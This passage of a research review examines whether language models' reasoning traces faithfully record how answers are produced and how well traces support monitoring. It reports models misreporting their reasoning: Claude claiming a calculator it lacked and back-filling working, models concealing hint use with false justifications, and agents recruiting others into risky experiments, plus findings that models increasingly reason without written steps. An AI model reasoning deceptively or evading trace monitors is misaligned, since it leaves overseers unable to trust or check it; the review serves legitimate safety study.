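Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often had high confidence in an answer other than its final one. On MATH-500, traces with these temporary answers averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces without them. The early part of the trace evidently helped produce the final answer, which supports the content explanation for these questions.

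Scalena and colleagues found that where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal. The choice of questions may explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer without a trace, which removed the easy ones for which R1's answer was readable from the start.

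They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

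The two conditions weren't evenly matched. Traces with changes after the boundary still contained all the correct earlier working, while traces with changes before the boundary ended there, leaving no later text that might correct the errors. The later text can affect the answer, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers, even if it seldom does so when unaltered. Scalena and colleagues warn that it may also have other uses, such as helping the model with follow-up questions.

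A probe could often find the boundary from the hidden states while the model was writing. On MATH-500, it signalled a final answer within two sentences after the boundary in 98% of traces for Qwen3-14B and 92% for gpt-oss-20b, but only 62% for Gemma. Probes trained on these maths problems also worked on logic puzzles and science questions, though with varying reliability.

Hidden states can also be a better guide than the text to which individual steps matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed steps from maths traces for as long as the model could still reach the correct answer. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps leading up to the answer were enough. A probe on the hidden states could tell the necessary steps from the removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, even before the model had written the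 steps that followed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, reached at most 60%, against 50% for guessing. The labels came from a method that also uses the model's internals, which may have favoured the probe, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels.

### Genuine and back-filled arithmetic

Finding an answer in a hidden state doesn't show how the model reached it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as "ends in 5". For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the output. They tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model.

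When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 during a chain of thought, the graph showed that it really used the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, only a guess.

In a third case, the prompt included a claim that someone had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written working changed to reach those, whereas a suggestion did not change the result of the square-root problem. This is a real case like the baker's count of 233 rolls,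 where the sums lead to an answer that came from somewhere else.

Claude's account of simple addition was wrong in another way. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the sum along one route, worked out along another that the last digit was 5, and combined the two results to get 95. Asked how it had done this, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation came after the answer, so it isn't a chain of thought, but it shows that a model can describe a standard method when it had used a different one.

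### What the tools can miss

The clearest results come from problems whose hidden steps have short names, such as 74 or "spider", which is why Brauer and colleagues chose them. A judgement about whether a contract is fair may depend on many weak considerations, none of which has to match a single word. The logit lens also can't detect information held in the attention patterns or in parts of the hidden state that don't correspond to vocabulary. The researchers didn't test a model trained to conceal its calculations.

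Probes can detect things that have no obvious word, but researchers have to decide in advance what to train them to find. Circuit tracing is more open-ended, but Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only the successes. Their graphs couldn't show why Claude attended to the suggested answer in the cosine problem, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

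All these methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply them to closed models. Even with full access, much of a model's activity remains hard to read. The patterns Anthropic's lens identifies make up less than a tenth of the activity in Claude. Removing them reduced multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but Claude still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, using processes the lens doesn't show.

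## What happens when a model's own reasoning is cut, altered or lengthened

Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on the reasoning text without looking inside the model. Unlike the experiments with flawed demonstrations, these tests alter the reasoning trace in the model's context when it answers.

On hard problems, erasing the whole trace greatly lowers accuracy, but changing one step or shuffling the sentences often has very little effect. Both can be true because a finished trace usually repeats its intermediate results and states the answer.

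### Cutting, mistakes and paraphrase in 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran an early set of these tests on the same 175-billion-parameter model that gained nothing from filler. Most of its traces were three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each trace short after each sentence in turn, had the model answer immediately, and checked whether that answer matched the one it gave after the full trace.

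In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original model had first multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

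For each test, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original trace remained, then used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means the change never affected the answer, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the trace.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
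| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

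The full trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tests but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, where the answer usually did not settle until the last two sentences.

Answers can depend on a trace without being more accurate because of it. LogiQA had the second-highest scores in both tests, but the traces raised its accuracy by only one point, so they must have changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

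On every task, the scores are higher for mistakes than for cutting, but part of that difference may be chance. The model wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and a new continuation can reach a different answer even when the earlier text is correct. At least 80% of the planted mistakes were plausible, but some of the others may not have tested much.

In the paraphrase test, a model that was not given the question reworded the beginning of each trace, and the original model then completed the trace. Accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost every task. This is evidence that the exact wording did not carry encoded reasoning, at least in this model's short traces.

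Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by counting how often writing a trace changed the model's answer. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from writing a trace. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, answers changed less often for larger models and, at any given model size, for easier problems. How much an answer depends on the trace therefore seems to vary with how hard the problem is for that model.

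### Erasing the trace of a reasoning model

He and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length: three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote its trace in a separate thinking block. The researchers then replaced the block's contents, closed the block and made the model answer immediately. They tested all four models on MATH-500 and also tested Qwen3-32B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

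Replacing the reasoning trace with filler of the same length lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025, which left it with almost no correct answers. Random tokens, repeats of the question and an empty block had similar effects.

Without their traces, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems, and the largest model solved the most. The loss in accuracy was about the same at every size, because the larger models solved more problems without traces but also used their traces to solve problems that the smaller ones could not solve at all.

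He and colleagues repeated the test on 19 versions of Qwen3 that they had trained further by reinforcement learning, some with random rewards given regardless of whether the answer was right. The pattern was much the same. In all 19, accuracy was 0.006 to 0.086 lower with filler than with an empty block, so the extra positions did not help these models. However, this filler was as long as a full trace, and very long filler also hurt the models that Jang and colleagues tested.

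Another experiment turned the permutation problems from the theoretical work into word problems. The model had to follow a series of rotations of an object and name its final orientation out of 60 possibilities. A table in the prompt showed where each rotation led. With four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with its reasoning trace and 1% of the time with filler, which is no better than guessing.

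The researchers had expected filler to do little harm on versions of the task that a shallow circuit can solve, such as addition modulo 60. But it did just as much harm there, cutting accuracy from 60% to 1%. Like the small models trained from scratch, these models wrote out their work one step at a time even when a parallel method existed.

In a task of counting marked items, Qwen3-32B needed its trace only when the input was long. On the shortest inputs, it scored 99% with its trace and 97% with filler. On inputs four times as long, it scored 97% with its trace and 17% with filler.

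### Cutting the trace partway

On AIME 2024, He and colleagues also kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's trace and checked whether it already contained the right answer.

| Share of the trace kept | Correct answers | Traces that already contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model answered correctly slightly less often than the answer appeared in its partial trace. It could apparently use an answer it had already written, but could rarely finish the remaining work without writing it out. On the easy multiple-choice questions, by contrast, R1's hidden states revealed the answer from the start.

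Only the averages match, though, and some of the apparent answers may be coincidences. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so the right number can appear in the working for another reason.

### Shuffled sentences and shuffled tokens

When He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of a trace, accuracy changed by at most 0.045 for any of the four main models on any benchmark. It fell by 0.092 for one of the versions they had trained further. The shuffled trace can still contain the answer, which is a much simpler explanation for the small changes than the order of the reasoning being irrelevant. If a trace for the bakery problem includes the sentence "So 233 rolls are left", that sentence survives the shuffle, and the model only has to find it.

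The order of the steps may still have mattered while the model was writing the trace, because the steps were shuffled only after the trace was finished. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the model had to write new traces, and shuffling the steps in the training traces removed most of the gain.

He and colleagues make the same point about what can be concluded when performance survives shuffling. They did not remove the sentences that state the answer before shuffling the rest, which would have been a better test of whether order matters. They also kept no copies of the traces, so nobody can run that test on the same traces.

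Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the trace did. Accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 0.333 for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500. The right answer still appeared intact in 33–45% of the shuffled traces, but no sentence identified it as the answer.

He and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having to put the tokens back in order, which is serial work it can't do in one pass. But the model may simply not have understood such unfamiliar input. Their own pair of hand-built models showed that a drop in accuracy after a shuffle is weak evidence about the trace.

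### Continuing after a planted error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step of a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation, for example by having someone buy 7 apples instead of 3. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they used verbal errors, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

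The table shows how often a wrong answer followed, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning text is decorative on easy tasks and that the answer depends on it on hard ones. Their results on hard tasks show that the text can steer the answer, but their results on easy tasks are much weaker evidence that it is decorative, because the model wrote new text after the planted error. If the planted step says that someone bought 7 apples, the model can look back at the question, write "5 + 3 = 8" and continue from the 8. It has then ignored the planted step, but its answer may still depend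 on the correct step it wrote next.

The DeepSeek model had even more opportunity to recover, because Jia and Mu planted the errors in the numbered steps it wrote after its thinking block. If that block was still in the input, the model could copy the answer it had already worked out there.

Wang and Reid gave models a solution with one wrong step and made them complete the words "The answer is", so they could not reason further before answering. On GSM8K, the wrong step lowered accuracy by about 5 to 7 points for Qwen models and by up to about 20 points for Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, models given a corrupted solution scored close to chance, 9 to 34 points below their scores with no reasoning. These models evidently used the text even when they would have done better without it.

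The position of the error had a smaller effect. Across the three datasets, Gemma gave a wrong answer after 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through its trace and 22.5% of those planted three-quarters of the way through, when the trace already contained more of the correct working.

### Difficulty or the kind of error

Jia and Mu also claim that the difficulty of the task matters far more than the kind of error. The GSM8K errors were numerical and the others were verbal, so the main comparison can't separate the two. The researchers therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

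| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| In a number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| In words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

On multistep arithmetic, switching from errors in words to errors in numbers made a difference of 46 points. With errors in words, switching from GSM8K to multistep arithmetic, which is harder, made a difference of only 12 points. An error in a number evidently does most harm when the model can't easily redo the calculation it belongs to. On two other tasks, involving logical expressions and counting objects, errors in numbers did slightly less harm than errors in words.

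The claim rests mainly on a regression over 28,584 continuations, which attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But the regression ranked multistep arithmetic as the hardest of four levels, and that level contained only errors in numbers, so the full 64.5% counted as an effect of difficulty. The rate for errors in words was lower on the same task than on MMLU, which the regression ranked as easier. The percentages also cover only the variation the regression could explain, roughly a tenth of the total judging from the published rates.

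Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence that difficulty matters, because the question format and the kinds of error were the same in every subject. In high-school psychology, where Gemma normally got 93% of questions right, it gave a wrong answer after 7.5% of the planted errors. In college mathematics, where it normally got 36% right, it gave a wrong answer after 52.2% of them.

The figure of 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. Two people checked a random sample of 60 continuations from the three datasets and found wrong answers in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, while the automatic grader had marked 44% as wrong. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the three datasets did not change.

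### Errors that the model corrects without saying so

A model that recovers from an error may point it out ("Wait, the problem says 3, not 7") or continue with the right value without mentioning the error. In the second case, the trace still contains a false step that the answer does not follow from, and someone who checked the trace might wrongly expect the answer to be wrong too.

Jia and Mu found that when Gemma recovered from an error on GSM8K, it almost always did so without mentioning the error. It ignored the error in 94.5% of continuations and openly corrected it in 1.6%. On MMLU, it ignored the error in 41.5% and openly corrected it in 36.3%, and on BIG-Bench Hard the figures were 37.4% and 21.7%.

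The split between open corrections and silent recoveries is unreliable. Another language model assigned many of the labels, and rewording its instructions changed the share of recoveries it labelled silent from 4% to 89%. Two people then labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4%. Of 119 recoveries that Jia and Mu had counted as open corrections, these annotators judged 86 to be silent. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so it doesn't give a reliable overall rate, but the published rates of silent recovery are probably too low.

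Some of these recoveries may not have required any correction. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the full expression is "not(True) and False", and the planted step wrongly evaluates "not(True)" as true. Gemma evaluated "not(True)" correctly and answered "False". But anything joined to "False" by "and" is false, so the answer would have been right even if Gemma had used the planted value.

Planted errors can't show how often models silently correct their own mistakes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such corrections in nine open models on seven benchmarks. After each step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the right answer, and compared it with whether the text had stated that answer yet. They counted a silent correction when the two disagreed for a while and then agreed again without any revision in the text.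 Silent corrections made up 5.2% of about 168,000 mismatches.

That figure is not a good estimate of how often models correct their own errors, because the two measures also disagree when a model has made no error and simply favours the right answer for a few steps before writing it down. In a later check, all 2,320 traces with a clear case of silent correction also met the criteria for at least one other kind of mismatch.

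### Replacing one step with text from another problem

Li and colleagues tested whether models use the reasoning steps that come after the probability of the right answer has stopped changing. In each of 1,733 traces, they replaced one of these steps with a step of the same length from another problem, left the rest of the trace intact, and had the model answer.

When Li and colleagues changed a late step in the reasoning, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It fell by 2.0 points when they replaced a nearby step and by 2.1 points when they replaced one at random. They conclude that models ignore the late steps.

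The difference is real but small, and replacing any single step did little harm. The rest of the trace often contained the answer or enough working to recover it. Having no trace was much worse. For the five models that Li and colleagues also tested without reasoning, average accuracy was 27.0% without a trace and 68.6% with one.

The exception was PrOntoQA, where replacing a late step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. In these logic puzzles about invented creatures such as wumpuses, the model follows a chain of rules in which each conclusion leads to the next.

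In a second test, Li and colleagues chose the late step at which the model assigned the highest probability to the right answer, cut the trace there and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same trace at a random step. They present this as their clearest causal evidence that the late text is unnecessary, but a cut at a step chosen this way was always likely to do better than a random one.

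The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was only 2.8 points, and it varied by task. It was 8.0 points on logical deduction puzzles and about zero on MATH-500 and graduate-level science. On PrOntoQA, cutting at the late step appeared to do harm, but that could be due to chance.

### Longer traces that follow the same plan

If extra computation were the main benefit of a trace, longer traces should give better answers even when they contain the same reasoning. Simply comparing long and short traces can't test this, because models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them. For Qwen3-4B, longer traces were associated with much lower accuracy.

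Rewriting a trace at a different length is not enough either, because the result may be unlike anything the model would have written. In a pilot, Wang and Reid used a procedure that accepts or rejects each token according to how likely the model was to choose it. The procedure rejected the first token of all 335 of their wordy rewrites.

Wang and Reid therefore had each model answer the same question many times and looked for pairs of its traces that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. On MATH-500, another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so it couldn't compare the results. The researchers then checked the most important pairs with a second, stronger judge.

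They tested 25 models on MATH-500. These are the differences in accuracy between the longer and shorter traces, in percentage points:

| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models not trained to reason at length | +0.4 | −2.4 |

Extra length helped the DeepSeek models slightly and made almost no difference to the other reasoning models. Wang and Reid found no such benefit in models that other groups had built from the same base, teacher and recipe, so they think the benefit is specific to DeepSeek's released versions. On GSM8K, extra length also helped some models that had no training in long reasoning, including Mistral 7B, which gained 7.9 points.

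Wang and Reid had a language model label what the additional text did, without telling it which trace had reached the right answer. Restating or elaborating on a step was no more common when the longer trace was right than when it was wrong. Checking a step was more common when the longer trace was right, both for the DeepSeek models and for the other reasoning models. In the DeepSeek models, substituting a result back into the problem was also more common in those traces. These correlations don't prove that the checks produced the right answers, because a model might check its work more often when a solution is going well.

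The design compares traces that follow the same plan, so it also leaves out cases where a longer trace could help because the model abandons a bad plan and tries another. The result therefore applies to the number of words a model uses on one plan. It does not show that models would do as well if they had to stop early on hard problems.

### Fuller prose and padding

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid supplied the reasoning themselves. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite correct GSM8K solutions at several lengths, then removed the final step so that the target model could not copy the answer. The shortest version, which averaged 19 words, raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer, so a few words with the right content provided most of the benefit.

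Fuller versions helped more. To test whether length alone explained this, Wang and Reid padded the shortest version to about 119 words with fluent text unrelated to the problem, then compared it with a fuller solution of about 139 words.

| Model | Padding added to the short version | Fuller solution compared with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
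| Yi-1.5 9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Wang and Reid's claim that padding recovered none of the benefit of fuller prose is nearly right, but Mistral 7B gained 4.9 percentage points from padding, about a sixth of what it gained from the fuller solution.

Wordy reasoning can help a model more than concise reasoning that contains the same calculations. In one of Wang and Reid's examples, someone has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise version is three equations, while the wordy one describes each purchase and gift. In tests with pairs like this, they hid the numbers in both versions before the target model read them. The model usually did better with the wordy version, typically by 1 to 4 points. When they removed the numbers more aggressively, the wordy version's typical advantage roughly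 tripled.

Without the numbers, the equations are little more than a row of placeholders, but the wordy version still describes what happened to the toys and in what order, so the words contain useful information. Models also don't normally read text this heavily censored, so the larger effect may not apply to ordinary traces.

Models can also do without most of the words in their traces. Wang and Reid compressed traces of about 300 words to about 27, keeping the same steps, and found no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 problems. On StrategyQA, fuller prose lowered accuracy for two of the four models they tested, by 4.4 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.6 for Yi-1.5 9B.

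## Whether reasoning text can be read as a record of how an answer was produced

Researchers already use reasoning traces as records. Puduppully and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, read the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents. METR reported that the agents had coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments, and that one had considered sacrificing its own success for the group. These findings are reliable only to the extent that the traces reflect what drove the agents' behavior.

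Erasing the reasoning text on hard problems removes most of a model's correct answers, so the answers often depend on the text. The text can still be a false or incomplete account of how the model produced them.

### Four questions with separate answers

The salt-marsh problem shows how validity and faithfulness can differ. To count the organs in one manatee, the model has to add 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea. The marsh also contains 21 manatees. If the model writes "manatees plus ilea", it gets the right number, but Puduppully and colleagues' checker rejects the step because it uses the wrong quantity.

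If the model really did look up the number of manatees, the rejected step is an accurate report of a mistake. A model that looked up the number of manatees but wrote "glands plus ilea" would pass the check with a false report. Checking the text alone therefore can't establish whether a step reports what the model did.

A faithful trace doesn't have to affect the answer either. A large model could solve the bakery problem in one pass and then write out the two steps it had used. The text would be accurate, but deleting it would not change the answer. Conversely, an answer can depend on text that is not a valid derivation, as it did for the arithmetic models trained on partly shuffled traces.

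Monitorability depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (the steps it took). In the example of the baker's count of 233 rolls, the written sums could show a monitor the process but not the influence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability to also include what an observer can learn from a system's actions and outputs.

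Much of the disagreement about traces arises because the best-known sceptical experiments test whether the trace influences the answer, while the main argument on the other side is about the process that produced the answer.

### The sceptical case

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling traces "thoughts". They argue that traces resemble human thinking because models learned to imitate its style, and that the resemblance gives users unjustified confidence in the answers.

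Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati, base part of their case on how developers train reasoning models. They point out that the published methods for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 reward a trace largely for leading to a correct answer, whether or not its steps are sound. But they draw a narrower conclusion than some sceptics. They say that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that their experiments did not measure faithfulness.

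Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model works. A convincing but false explanation could do serious harm in fields such as medicine and law, so they want researchers to check traces against causal evidence about the model.

Nothing in training guarantees that a trace is faithful, but it doesn't follow that most traces are unfaithful. Training doesn't reward readable hidden states either, yet Brauer and colleagues could read atomic numbers from them. If a trace helps because it stores real intermediate results, it will be partly accurate as a by-product. Experiments are needed to determine how accurate traces are in practice.

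### Hints that models use but don't mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the right answer was always (A). The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then chose (A) more often on the real question and wrote reasoning that supported that choice without mentioning the pattern. Neither model had been trained in long reasoning.

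Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added answer hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. In most of these cases, someone reading the trace to find out what influenced the answer would not have learned that the hint had changed it.

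In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning that they had used the hints. This is more misleading than omission alone, because the reader is given a reason that played no part in the choice.

Hint experiments are a demanding test of whether reasoning text reveals what influenced an answer, but they are poorly suited to testing whether it records how the model computed that answer. A hint gives the model an answer, so a question that would otherwise need a long derivation needs only a lookup. The model can do this in one pass, without writing anything about the hint. Low rates of mentioning the hint are therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning text omits steps of a calculation that the model could not do without writing them out.

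This may also explain why Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on the easier MMLU. A harder question makes a hint more valuable but no harder to use, so the result need not conflict with the idea that traces are more informative on hard tasks.

At the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence a model's written steps even if the model never mentions it, according to Exame. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a test requiring them to mention the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

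Suppose a model would normally answer a physics question by choosing a formula that leads to B. Given a hint that the answer is C, it chooses another formula, applies it correctly and gets C. If the model relies on its written reasoning, the hint has affected the answer through that reasoning, and altering the formula in the text would change the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace can affect the answer even if it doesn't mention a hint. Their objection is less useful to someone who wants to know why the model chose that formula. The trace in this example would help produce the answer and describe the calculation accurately, but a monitor looking for the hint's influence still wouldn't find it.

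### Inserted reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead wrote the influence into the trace. They asked three open reasoning models for lists with no single correct answer, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of 50 requests, they identified an item that the model almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

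The researchers then inserted a first-person sentence into the trace, giving a reason the model should avoid mentioning Einstein, and let the model continue. In the extreme version, the reason was hatred of humans. In the plausible version, it was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein and counted how often it acknowledged the inserted reason as its own.

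All figures are percentages:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, nothing inserted | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Included the item, extreme reason | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Included the item, plausible reason | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Acknowledged the extreme reason | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Acknowledged the plausible reason | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but the arithmetic errors that Jia and Mu planted in GSM8K traces seldom led to wrong answers. A model can use an arithmetic question to correct an error in the trace, whereas nothing in a request to name great scientists contradicts a decision to leave one out. The inserted sentence was also close to an instruction. The insertion experiment shows that a trace can change an answer when the model has no independent way to check the trace, but not that models follow their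 traces as closely on other tasks.

In a case study about Abraham Lincoln, the model attributed the omission to the user when the researchers put the sentence in the user's prompt, but treated the omission as its own decision when they put the same sentence in the trace.

The rates of acknowledgement may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every trace they altered, which seems to include cases where the model had kept the item and so had no omission to explain. If so, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons, among the cases where it really left the item out, could be as high as

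35.3 / (100 − 43.6) ≈ 63%

The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so the reluctance to acknowledge those is real.

When models didn't mention the inserted reason, they gave made-up ones, such as a preference for a diversity of scientific fields. But they gave these explanations after the answer, in reply to a question. The trace still contained the sentence about hating humans, so anyone who read it would have found the cause of the omission. The study is good evidence against relying on what a model later says about its reasons, and if anything it supports reading the trace. Because the researchers inserted this reason, the study can't show how often a model's own reasons appear in its traces.

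### Why hard tasks may keep traces informative

Korbak and colleagues give the main argument for continuing to read traces. A transformer can return information to its lower layers only by writing tokens, so it must write down some of its intermediate results when a task has enough serial steps. Those results will normally be in a language people can read, because models learned to write from human text. The trace for such a task may omit a lot, but it will contain some of the work that produced the answer.

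Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring traces lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor them may be fragile; they don't claim that the record is complete. For serial tasks, the necessity theorem that He and colleagues proved supports the first part of the argument, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will be readable.

Evidence from monitoring fits this view. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that most leading reasoning models of the time were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. It also reports that reading traces can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at actions and final outputs.

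The weakness of the argument is that a task can force a model to write its steps without forcing it to write its reasons. An agent choosing a supplier from 200 quotes may need to write out the delivery schedule if every date depends on earlier ones. But if a remark in the prompt has biased the agent towards one company, that bias requires no extra serial steps. It could affect which quotes the agent examines first or which risks it mentions, and the schedule in the trace would still be correct.

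*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* makes the same general point and proposes several levels of necessity rather than a division into necessary and unnecessary. A model might need the trace for one part of a task but not for another.

Both sides' arguments depend on how hard the task is for the model to do in one pass. The argument from necessity is weak on easy tasks, such as the MMLU questions on which a probe could predict R1's answer before R1 had written anything. The hint experiments still apply on hard tasks, but only to influences that can act without written steps. Difficulty for the model can differ from difficulty for people, since a large model might need only recall to answer a question about an obscure enzyme that most people couldn't answer.

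### What models can now do without writing

The boundary between problems that models can solve without written working and those they can't has moved quickly. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. One test behind this finding measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working.

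OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier had managed only problems estimated to take students about 6 minutes or less. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

The result means that readers can't assume a model needed its written working just because a problem is hard for a good student. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra did 40 minutes' worth of dependent steps in its layers, because human solving time is only a rough guide to the number of serial steps. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that leads to a three-line solution, and a model that recognises the idea at once can skip the search.

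In AISI's full paper on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties had weakened faster than they had expected. AISI had already warned in May that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless developers and others acted (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, *Loss of Oversight*, 2026).

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects reasoning without a chain of thought to pretraining. It found that models did better at such reasoning when their base models, the versions that exist before any further training, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

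perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so usually makes a model better at almost everything, so models may do more reasoning without written steps simply as they improve.

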